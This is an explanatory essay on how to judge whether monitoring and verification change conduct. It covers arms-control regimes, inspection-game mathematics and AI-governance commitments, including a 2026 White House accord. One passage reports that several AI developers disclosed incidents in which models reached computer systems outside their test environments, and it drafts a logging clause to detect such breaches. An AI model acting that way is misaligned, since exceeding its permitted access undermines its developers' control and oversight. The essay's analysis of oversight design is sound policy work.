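# How to judge whether monitoring and verification change conduct, in arms control and AI governance

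## What monitoring and verification are, and what it means for them to work

Parties to an agreement use monitoring and verification to find out whether the others are keeping it. The terms come mostly from arms control. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, dates the first verification provisions in US–Soviet agreements to the late 1950s. Labour inspectors, environmental regulators and auditors do similar work, and outside evaluators now do some of it at companies that build AI. Checking costs money and exposes secrets, and the people who pay for it usually assume it makes the checked party behave better. Whether it does is hard to establish, because the answer depends on what that party would have done if nobody had been watching.

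### Three activities that are easy to run together

Monitoring is collecting information about what a party to a commitment is doing. Verification is judging from that information whether the party is keeping the commitment. Enforcement is what others do to make the party keep it, by penalising a breach or rewarding compliance. *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft's essay on how international bodies handle arms control violations, distinguishes the three in roughly this way, and notes that in popular usage "verification" often includes collecting the information. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, a UN disarmament institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, uses the word in that broader sense. The narrower sense is more useful here because information can be collected well and judged badly, or the reverse.

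Suppose a town lets a quarry operate on condition that it sets off no explosives after 5 p.m. A neighbour does the monitoring with a microphone on her wall, which logs the time and loudness of every bang. When the log shows a bang at 5.20, an official at the town hall does the verification by deciding whether the noise was a blast or a lorry tipping stone, whether the microphone's clock was right, and whether a charge that misfired at 4.55 and went off late counts as a breach (conduct that the commitment forbids, or a failure to do what it requires). If the council then fines the quarry or suspends its licence, that is enforcement.

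Any of the three can happen without the others. The microphone can run for years while nobody reads the log. The official can conclude that the quarry broke the condition and the council can do nothing, perhaps because the quarry employs half the town. A hostile council can also fine the quarry because of a rumour.

In arms control, different people often do the three jobs, and this is partly deliberate. Ifft explains that inspection teams under the US–Russian treaties may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This keeps relations in the field calmer. It also reflects the limits of inspection, since inspectors see one place at one time, and a sound judgement may need satellite images or intelligence they have never seen. Governments decide afterwards whether there was a violation. Woolf calls that stage essentially political, because officials have to decide how much doubt they can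 accept as well as what the data show.

### From a commitment to changed conduct

Woolf divides a verification regime into five components: treaty language, monitoring, analysis of the data, evaluation of whether the other country has complied, and resolution, in which the country that suspects a breach decides how to respond. The list suits a government deciding whether to trust a treaty. Somebody who wants to know whether checking alters behaviour needs to split the early stages more finely and to follow the story past the response, to what the checked party does next. That gives a chain of eight links:

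1. A checkable commitment, worded so that an observer can tell a breach from permitted conduct. "No blasting after five" passes. "Considerate blasting" does not.
2. A chance of detection. The detection probability is the chance that somebody notices a given breach within a given time.
3. Access to the places, people or data where a breach would show.
4. A credible monitor, competent enough to recognise a breach and independent enough for others to believe the result.
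5. Usable records, so that the monitor can test what the party claims and others can test what the monitor claims.
6. A finding, which is the monitor's stated conclusion that a breach or a defect exists.
7. Corrective action, which is a change that removes the breach or defect. A reply, a promise or a fine is something else.
8. Changed conduct: the party acts differently from how it would have acted without the checking, and goes on doing so.

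The last two are easy to confuse. A quarry that reschedules its Tuesday blasts after a complaint has taken corrective action, but its conduct has hardly improved if it also starts blasting late in a second pit, out of range of the microphone.

A failure at any step can leave the whole arrangement without effect. The wording failed in the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads without defining which warheads counted. Woolf observes that neither side could therefore confirm the other's number. Access has failed in Iran, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, have been unable to enter the sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). In North Korea's case, the failure came after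 the finding of non-compliance, which the IAEA's board reported to the UN Security Council in 2003. The council had still not acted when Ifft wrote his essay. Woolf writes that American critics of the Cold War treaties raised this last problem as a general objection, arguing that close monitoring of Soviet forces was beside the point because Washington would lack the means or the will to respond to whatever it saw.

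A chain with many links can fail often even if each link is reliable. If each of the seven links that precede changed conduct held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would hold together just under half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Independence is unrealistic, because a government that shuts inspectors out will probably also keep poor records for them, so failures cluster. One link can also partly make up for another's failure. When access fails, a state can still get some information from satellites and other sensors that it operates from outside the other state's territory, which arms controllers call national technical means. UNIDIR and VERTIC use "synergy" to mean that several partial sources, compared with one another, can reveal more than each does separately.

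The other qualification is deterrence. A quarry manager who expects somebody to read the log and the council to fine him may never blast late, which leaves nothing to find or correct. His beliefs about the chain deter him, whether or not they are accurate. A weak regime can therefore deter while its weakness stays hidden, and a strong one can fail if the checked party thinks it is a bluff. UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that simply having a verification system deters to some degree, since a violator can never be sure that a violation will go unnoticed or stay secret. They concede that it can do little about a party that does not mind being caught.

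### Three meanings of "effective"

People who call a monitoring regime effective may mean that the monitors carried out the planned visits, collected the forms and published the reports. They may mean that the monitors detected the breaches that occurred. Or they may mean that the monitored party changed its conduct. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Official American use of "effective" verification refers to detection. Woolf writes that in the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration wanted to detect lesser violations too, because of the political harm they could do, and renamed the standard "effective verification". As described in Senate testimony, the two standards were much alike. Woolf states explicitly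 that neither covers whether Washington would respond to a breach. A treaty could therefore meet the stricter standard without changing the other side's behaviour.

Inspection counts are evidence only of procedure. A count of zero shows that nobody looked, and any higher count measures effort. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that its inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in the previous year, at over 1,400 facilities, and that the agency had drawn conclusions about 179 states. In the same briefing, he said that 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium remained unverified. Both statements can be true because the count covers places inspectors could enter, and the most serious doubts tend to concern places they could not. The total would also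 be the same whether inspectors had caught every breach at those 1,400 facilities or missed every one.

Counting findings comes closer to measuring detection, but a low count could mean either that there were few breaches or that the monitor missed them. Telling which requires a second source of information about what happened, which can take a long time to appear. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014. But in May 2026, well over a year after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, OPCW inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions that he had hidden from them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

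Changed conduct is the hardest of the three to show, because full compliance does not establish it. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, told senators that the Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification because it merely codified reductions that each side had already announced, and Woolf adds that the United States planned to make its cuts with or without a treaty. Even if inspectors had found every warhead limit respected, that would not have shown that inspections changed either side's conduct. Any voluntary regime raises the same doubt, known as the selection problem, because the parties that accept monitoring may be the ones that would have complied anyway.

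### Reassurance

A verification regime may be worth having even if it doesn't change the conduct of the parties it checks. Honest parties have an interest in proving that they are honest, and verification lets them do so in what UNIDIR and VERTIC call an "open, official, systematic and continuing way". The other side gets most of the benefit, because it can stop preparing for a breach that isn't happening. In November 2009, when the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms was about to lapse, Senator Jon Kyl regretted that the United States would lose information that had given it confidence in its understanding of Russian forces. Woolf reports that many analysts thought this habit of openness and cooperation was the main reason to continue the inspections.

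Reassurance depends on the same chain, however, and it can mislead. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a state in breach may occasionally use the process to be declared compliant. Ifft advises that an international body may know enough to say that a state is breaking its commitments, but should be careful about certifying that a state is keeping them, since nobody may have visited the relevant site. Reassurance is also lost when inspectors lose access. In a report quoted in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA said in November 2026 that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material. This is not a finding of diversion, but if Iran has diverted nothing, it currently has no accepted way to show that.

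### The main regimes

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from seven regimes. Four rest on treaties. Under IAEA safeguards, the agency uses inspections and accounting to check that states keep declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds 193 states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The other two were bilateral and have ended: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which Woolf describes as the first to provide for extensive cooperative measures on American and Soviet soil, and New START, which was in force from 2011 to 5 February 2026. Its expiry left Moscow and Washington without any formal arms control treaty for the first time since the 1970s, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen that November and promised dialogue on nuclear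 risks but announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers who use such tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law has two layers of checking. An auditor examines the tool, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to check that the employer had the audit done. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller added a third layer in December 2025 by auditing the department, and called its enforcement "ineffective".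 The department has since gained staff and money, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement.

The remaining two concern the companies that develop advanced AI. Some have published commitments about how they will test and secure their models, and some let outsiders examine their models or their safeguards.

| Regime | Who checks whom | For what | Status in late 2026 |
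|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | The IAEA checks states | That nuclear material stays in peaceful use | In force; Cyprus Mail reports no access to Iran's bombed sites since June 2025 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The OPCW checks member states | That they destroy their chemical weapons and keep none | In force; the OPCW is short of money, according to Homeland Security Newswire |
| INF Treaty | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, checked each other | That neither kept the missiles the treaty banned | No longer in force |
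| New START | The United States and Russia checked each other | That strategic nuclear forces stayed within agreed limits | Expired 5 February 2026 |
| Local Law 144 | Auditors check hiring tools; the city checks employers | That employers obtain and publish yearly bias audits and notify candidates | In force, with enforcement under criticism and the city agency expanding |
| Voluntary AI commitments | Mostly the company checks itself | That it tests and secures its models as promised | In use; each company writes its own and can revise it |
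| Outside evaluation of AI developers | Private evaluators and government institutes check companies | What models can do, and whether safeguards work | In use, largely on terms the company agrees to |

The two AI rows overlap less than they seem to. An outside evaluator who measures how well a model writes malicious code collects information about the model, which may be valuable. But this is verification only if the company has committed to limit that ability, or to take some precaution once the model reaches a certain level, because otherwise the evaluator has no breach to look for.

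## Stating a commitment so that a breach can be recognised

A monitor can recognise a breach only if the people who wrote the commitment decided what would count as one. They need to settle six things: whom the commitment binds, what object or activity the monitor counts, how much of it is allowed, when the obligation starts, what evidence suffices, and who decides if the parties disagree. The quarry's condition, no explosives after 5 p.m., covers the first four well enough. It doesn't specify what evidence suffices or who settles disputes, so the town hall official had to puzzle over lorries, clocks and a late misfire.

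### How treaty drafters closed the gaps

American and Soviet negotiators took about twenty years to learn to write terms that made a breach easy to recognise. In the 1972 agreements on strategic arms, each side promised not to conceal its forces in ways that would impede the other's satellites and sensors, but Woolf notes that the agreements did not specify which activities would do so. The 1979 SALT II treaty was slightly tighter. It banned the deliberate denial of telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, whenever the denial would impede verification. But the treaty did not list the data that verification required, so the country testing the missile decided for itself what it could encrypt. In the 1991 START treaty, the two sides dropped the qualification. They agreed not to encrypt telemetry or otherwise deny access to it, and to exchange tapes of it, so they generally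 no longer had to argue about whether a particular piece of encryption impeded verification.

Drafters also chose what to count according to what a monitor could see. SALT II set different limits for some similar weapons, such as bombers that could carry nuclear-armed cruise missiles and bombers that could not, and each side had to build the two kinds with differences that the other could observe. Woolf calls such extra duties, which help a country check the main one, "collateral constraints". Another example is a rule that a country must keep all weapons subject to a limit at named sites. Under that rule, one such missile photographed elsewhere is a breach, and the monitor need not count the whole force to prove it.

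The Moscow Treaty did not define the warheads it limited, and it set no interim deadlines. Its limit of 2,200 deployed strategic warheads for each side applied only on 31 December 2012, so neither side could comply with it or breach it before that day. New START superseded the treaty in February 2011, so the limit never applied.

### How small a breach the monitor must notice

The limit set by a commitment differs from the smallest breach that a monitor undertakes to detect. A state under full IAEA safeguards may not divert any nuclear material to weapons, so even a gram is a breach. But weighing and sampling cannot detect every gram, so the agency plans its inspections around a larger amount, the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For uranium, the figure counts only uranium-235, the isotope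 that sustains a chain reaction. It is 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kilograms in less enriched uranium.

The agency also has goals for how quickly it should detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. The goal is one month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment for use in a bomb.

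Numbers like these let outsiders tell how far a monitor has fallen short. The 440 kilograms of Iranian uranium that inspectors cannot verify is enriched to about 60%, so it contains some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The one-month goal has gone unmet for well over a year.

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that the agency's figures were far too high and should be cut to an eighth. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and they estimated that a skilled designer could get an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT from about 1 kilogram. The figures allow for material lost in processing, but that hardly accounts for a factor of eight.

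A better defence of the present definition is that a smaller number would not improve measurement. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, which is ten significant quantities on the present definition and eighty on the critics'. The critics seem to be right about how little plutonium a bomb needs, but at a plant like that their figure would mainly show more accurately how far measurement falls short. It would matter more at small sites, where inspectors can count sealed items and would have to check more of them.

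### "Effective verification" and the argument over small breaches

American governments have faced the same choice with missiles. Woolf starts from the premise that no treaty is "100% verifiable", so officials have to say which breaches they can accept missing. The 1970s standard of "adequate" verification required only timely detection of militarily significant violations, while the Reagan administration's "effective" verification was supposed to cover lesser ones too. The two terms are no longer clearly distinguished, and Woolf's summary uses "effective" for the older standard.

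Reagan's officials believed the Soviet Union had shown that it would break some provisions even when doing so created no military risk for the United States. The two camps disagreed about how to interpret a small breach. Someone concerned with the military balance can ignore a few undeclared missiles among thousands, but they matter to anyone judging whether the other side means to keep its word, because a government that cheats where it gains little may well cheat where it gains a lot.

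In practice the stricter camp accepted a lower standard. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for the Reagan administration, testified in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a "militarily meaningful" force for any period without the United States getting some indication. He attributed his confidence to the clarity of the treaty's text and its associated restrictions as well as to the inspections.

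The threshold for a "militarily significant" breach can also change over time. In 2002 Rumsfeld told senators that the United States no longer sized its forces in response to the Russian threat. On that reasoning, even a Russian refusal to reduce would have given Washington no cause to add forces, so a breach that would have alarmed officials in 1980 would have mattered little in 2002. The monitoring government sets the threshold and the treaty does not state it, but a party that guesses where it lies can cheat just below it.

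### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Most promises by AI companies contain far less that can be counted. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, marking AI-generated content, and protecting model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

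Even the scope was loose. The July 2023 version applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose models trailed the leaders had promised nothing about them. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, which left out any weaker model the company might release later. Neither version included a way to measure "overall more powerful". (New York's Local Law 144 has a similar gap, since employers can decide that their hiring software falls outside its definition.)

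To make the companies' promises checkable, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each. It scores all 16 companies on documents they had published by the end of 2024. The indicators are worded exactly as in the commitments to stay faithful to them, so some are still vague. One, for example, is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. The scorers developed specific criteria as they worked, partly by noticing where they disagreed. This is sensible, but it means they graded the companies against criteria that did not exist when the companies signed.

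The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, with 13% (four). Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The three indicators in that area were cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

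A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without publicising it. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company with a good insider-threat programme has an obvious reason not to describe it. Some signatories also largely do not develop models, so a promise to secure weights fits them poorly. The zeros on weight security are therefore weak evidence of a breach, even though they are the study's most striking result. A zero on public reporting comes much closer to being a breach, because that commitment was to publish. Scores of one also need care, since each rests on the company's own account, which nobody checked.

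A high score does not show that the pledge caused the conduct either. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and companies that signed earlier tended to do better. This pattern would appear if the pledge had changed practice most at the companies that took it most seriously, but also if the leading developers already tested their models and ran safety teams, and signed because the pledge required little change. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations. The automated search covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed and a year and a half before Apple did, so it could count earlier measures as evidence that a company had kept the pledge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend that signatories publish a report after six months, partly to clarify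 whether they have done anything they would not have done anyway.

### The 2026 Accord, line by line

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it has one page of text and one of signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company is to have "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) and keep the models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways". An internal team is to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess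 them, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The pact's verbs weaken all of this. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because a company that implements nothing has not contradicted a statement about what it believes. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards. The criticism is slightly too harsh, since the signatories also say in the closing lines that their companies "are committed to doing this". But "this" refers to the same loosely worded layers,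 which do badly against the six requirements.

| What a checkable commitment settles | What the Accord contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Six signatories, and a statement about "every company" training and deploying frontier models | A definition of "frontier", and a clear duty for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips |
| What the monitor counts | Capabilities, alignment, hacking, "unintended" access | Definitions of alignment and of unintended access |
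| How much is too much | "Robust" controls that operate "as intended" | Any level at which controls stop being robust |
| When it starts | Problems "promptly" resolved, meetings held "regularly" | A start date and every deadline |
| What evidence suffices | Reports to a board committee | An audit standard, and any duty to publish |
| Who decides | The company's own team, its auditor and its board | Anyone outside the arrangement who can rule that a company broke its promise |

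Lawyers and policy researchers noticed most of these gaps within days. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, on the undefined terms. It also reports the view of Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, that companies can define safety for themselves. Even "super intelligence", which appears in the pledge's title, has not yet been defined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that Trump issued an order the same day asking for a proposed federal definition within 60 days.

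The clauses on the auditor and the board committee are the easiest to check, because a reporter could ask a company whether it has them. But they set no deadline, so a company that still had no auditor in 2028 could claim to be working on it. A company could also have an auditor that tests very little. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the signatories set no detailed standards for what auditors must test, which leaves that to the contracts companies sign with their evaluators.

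The National Law Review argues that rules prescribing every safeguard could quickly become obsolete, and that independent assessment may cope better with changing technology. This is a reason to leave technical details, such as a particular firewall, out of a commitment, but it doesn't justify omitting a start date or the name of whoever decides.

The clause on hacking would gain most from redrafting. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments, so the problem is real, but under the present wording the company is the natural judge of what it intended. A checkable version might run:

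> From 1 January 2027, each signatory will keep a dated list of the computer systems that its models may reach during training and internal testing. It will list only systems that it owns or whose owners have agreed in writing to the access. Any connection or attempted connection by a model to an unlisted system is a breach. The signatory will keep complete network logs for two years, give its external auditor access to them, and report every breach to the auditor within 72 hours. The auditor will decide whether a breach occurred and will publish the number of breaches each quarter.

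Identifying a breach no longer requires judging intent, much as START removed the question of whether encryption impeded verification. But the clause now fits people's worries less well. A model breaches it by trying a mistyped address, but not by stealing passwords from a listed system. The clause also leaves out models that browse the web for customers, since nobody could list in advance every site they might need. Grading breaches by severity could deal with the mistyped address, but somebody would then have to judge severity, and the company would want to do that itself.

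## How likely detection must be to deter a breach

A party tempted to breach an agreement will consider how likely the breach is to be detected and what would happen if it were, so clear wording alone will not deter it.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose the quarry gains *g* if it blasts after five and gets away with it. If the council punishes it, it ends up worse off by *L* than if it had complied. Let *p* be the detection probability and *r* the probability that a finding brings the penalty. The quarry then suffers the penalty with probability *p* × *r* and otherwise keeps its gain, so a late blast is worth on average

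(1 − *pr*) × *g* − *pr* × *L*.

Complying is worth zero on this scale, so it pays at least as well as the breach when

*p* × *r* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the threshold is 0.2. If every finding leads to the penalty, a one-in-five chance of detection is enough. If only a quarter of findings do (*r* = 0.25), the chance of detection, *p*, has to be 0.8. If *r* is below 0.2, no detection rate is high enough to deter a breach, because *p* cannot exceed 1.

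Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) reach the same threshold in *Inspection and crime prevention* for people who risk a fine. They calculate the chance of detection by multiplying the chance of an inspection by the chance that it catches the violator. An inspector who misses half the violators he visits must therefore visit twice as often as one who catches them all.

The condition is hard to meet when a monitor's findings lead only to repairs. If an auditor can only ask a company to fix a fault, *L* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1, so the company loses little by waiting to see whether the auditor notices. The threshold also rises if the party keeps its gain even when punished, as a state does when it learns something from a banned missile test. The product *pr* must then reach *g*/*L*, which is 0.25 for a penalty four times the gain.

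### How many items an inspector has to check

Inspectors can seldom look at everything, so *p* often depends on the size of a random sample. If *d* of *N* items are in breach and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that miss every bad item. With 5 bad items among 100, checking 44 gives a 94.9% chance and checking 45 gives 95.4%, so an inspector who wants 95% must check 45.

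Statisticians often aim for 95%, but the figure has no special standing in deterrence. With the same gain of 1 and loss of 4, the number of checks needed depends heavily on what happens after a finding:

| Chance that a finding brings the penalty | Detection probability needed | Checks needed if 5 of 100 items are bad | Checks needed if 1 of 100 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 40 |
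| 0.25 | 0.8 | 27 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 96 | 100 |
| Below 0.2 | Out of reach | None suffices | None suffices |

The last column matters because the party chooses how many items to tamper with, and one may be enough. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes stores of spent nuclear fuel in Europe with 80 to 190 sealed casks. Each cask holds 19 fuel elements, each containing about 8 kilograms of plutonium, a significant quantity, so an operator who wants that much needs to break only one seal. Checking a seal takes about five minutes, and a one-day visit leaves two or three hours for this, so an inspector can check 24 to 36 seals. In a store of 100 casks, that gives the inspector a 24–36% chance of finding the one broken seal. According to the table, that chance would deter the operator if a penalty were certain to follow detection, but not if it followed only half the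 time.

A longer list of items does not necessarily require more checks. If 500 of 10,000 items are bad, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 5 are bad, the same chance requires about 4,500 checks. The same calculation would apply to inspectors sampling AI chips in a large data centre.

All these figures assume that the inspector recognises a bad item whenever he checks one. If he recognises it only half the time, the chance of finding the broken seal falls to 12–18%. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann's *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* describes a remedy consistent with IAEA practice, which is to take a series of increasingly sensitive measurements on smaller and smaller samples.

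### Why both sides randomise

The sampling formula applies when a party hides bad items in advance. A party that can choose when to breach will also try to predict the inspector's visits. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In a simple version, the party faces the same gain and loss as before, and every finding brings the penalty. The inspector loses 1 from a visit, 10 from a missed breach, and 5 from a caught breach, including the visit. Each cell gives the party's payoff and then the inspector's.

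| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Party breaches | −4, −5 | 1, −10 |
| Party complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Neither side can keep to a predictable plan. If the inspector always visited, the party would always comply, so the inspector would stop visiting to save himself the trip. The party would then breach. In equilibrium, the inspector visits with probability 0.2, the deterrence threshold, at which the party does equally well by breaching or complying. The party breaches with probability 1/6, at which the inspector's average loss is 1.67 whether he visits or stays away.

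In this game, raising the party's loss from 4 to 9 halves how often the inspector needs to visit, but the party still breaches one time in six because that rate depends only on the inspector's costs. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit the general result to Tsebelis, who applied inspection games to crime. The result changes if the inspector has other incentives. In their own model he collects the fine, so a bigger fine gives him more reason to visit, and breaches become rarer.

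### Spreading a few visits over many occasions

Much of this theory grew out of the negotiations on a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) recounts that the United States demanded seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. An inspector with a quota must decide whether to use a visit on the latest suspicious tremor or save it for a later tremor. In 1962 Melvin Dresher modelled this choice as a game in which the inspector has *m* visits to spread over *n* occasions. The other party can count the visits and breaches at most once.

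Suppose an inspector can make only one visit, on any of 20 occasions. If he always saves it for the last occasion, the party can safely breach earlier, and if he always uses it on the first, the party can safely breach at any time afterwards. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves this game and several extensions. When the penalty is four times the gain, the inspector visits on each of the first 19 occasions with probability 1/24 and on the last with probability 5/24. A party that reaches the last occasion without a visit knows that one is coming, and complies.

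The value of surprise depends on what other checks there are. In Dresher's game, a single visit on a known date would catch nobody. In one of the models that Avenhaus and Krieger analyse, a full inventory at the end of the year catches any diversion, and the inspector can make one extra visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The inspector does best by choosing these dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Detection then takes five and a half months on average, whenever in the first half of the year the operator starts diverting. If the inspector announced a mid-year visit instead, the operator could have six months, so randomising speeds up detection by only about two weeks on average.

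### Announcing the odds

An inspector can do better still by publicly committing to a probability of visiting while keeping the dates secret. In the game in the table, if he commits to visiting slightly more than 20% of the time, the party does strictly better by complying, so it always complies. The inspector's average loss then falls from 1.67 to about 0.2, with practically the same number of visits. Without the commitment, the party would not always comply, because it would know that if it did, the inspector would be tempted to skip the visits.

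Michael Maschler applied this idea to Dresher's game in 1966, and von Stengel extended it to parties that may breach several times. The party complies as long as the inspector has visits left and breaches once they run out. If it wants to breach only once, and the penalty is *b* times the gain, the chance that it gets the opportunity is

C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0)*b*^*m* + C(*n*, 1)*b*^(*m*−1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)].

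With 20 occasions and *b* = 4, this is 79% for one inspection, 42% for three and under 4% for seven. The stakes are invented, but the results suggest that the difference between three and seven inspections was worth arguing over.

A commitment to inspect or to accuse has to be believable. Maschler imagined an inspector using a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect, and a treaty could fix the wheel's odds and let both sides check them. O'Neill is sceptical about commitments to accuse, because a government that promised to act on weak evidence may later prefer to keep quiet and save the treaty. He thinks modellers should not assume such promises hold unless they can name something that would force the government to keep them. This seems right, so inspectors can probably commit to a detection rate more easily than governments can commit to a punishment rate.

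### When most alarms are false

The inspectors in these games never accuse an innocent party, but real tests sometimes flag compliant sites. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sites are in breach, and a test flags 95% of the sites in breach and 5% of the compliant ones. It flags 19 sites in breach and 49 compliant ones, so even with a test this good, 72% of the alarms are false. Its negative results are much more reliable, since only one of the 932 unflagged sites is in breach.

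The reason is that breaches are rare. Before the test, the odds that a site is in breach are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alarm is 19 times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one (0.95/0.05), so it raises the odds to 19 to 49. If the flagged sites then go through a second test that is equally accurate and makes its errors independently of the first, it will flag about 18 of the 19 guilty sites and two or three of the 49 innocent ones. Nearly nine in ten of the sites flagged twice will be in breach.

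False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a party that may suffer the penalty anyway has less reason to comply. If an innocent party triggers a finding with probability *a*, and such a finding is as likely to bring the penalty as a true one, compliance pays when

*r* × [*p*(*g* + *L*) − *aL*] ≥ *g*.

With the usual gain of 1 and loss of 4, and a penalty certain to follow any alarm, a 10% false-alarm rate raises the detection probability needed to deter a breach from 0.2 to 0.28, and a 50% rate raises it to 0.6. A detection probability therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. As O'Neill points out, a monitor that always declares a breach will detect every one.

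A good verification system can make alarms harder to interpret because it deters breaches, so a larger share of alarms may be false. O'Neill compares a poor test, which flags 30% of breaches and 20% of innocent conduct, with a better one that flags 76% and 10%. In his model, the party knows which test it faces. Under the poor test it cheats 53% of the time, and 63% of alarms are correct. Under the better test it cheats only 12% of the time, but just 50% of alarms are correct. O'Neill was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted verification that left little ambiguity. His example shows that this was the wrong thing to ask for, because the observer is much better off with the better test even though its alarms are more ambiguous.

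But better tests do not always reduce cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, a new test halves false alarms from 20% to 10% and raises hits slightly, from 44% to 46%, so the observer accuses more cautiously. As a result, cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%, though both sides still prefer the new test.

Such caution means that *p* and *r* are not independent. A monitor can raise *p* by reporting weaker evidence, but more of its alarms will then be false, which gives whoever imposes the penalty more reason to hesitate. If *r* falls as a result, *p* × *r* may not rise.

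### What the condition takes for granted

Applying the condition requires values for the gain and the loss, which outsiders rarely have. If the gain is 1 and the loss could be anything from 1 to 9, the threshold could be anything from 0.5 to 0.1. Avenhaus and Krieger admit that in many applications analysts can estimate such values only very roughly or not at all. Some of their inspection plans don't require them. The plan with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 is the inspector's best whether or not it deters the operator, so the inspector can use it without knowing the gain or loss, but won't know whether it deters. They also recall a dispute at the IAEA, where officials wanted to rely on detection probabilities even for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". He had a point, because a state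 that believes a bomb would save it from invasion has a far higher threshold than one that hardly wants a bomb.

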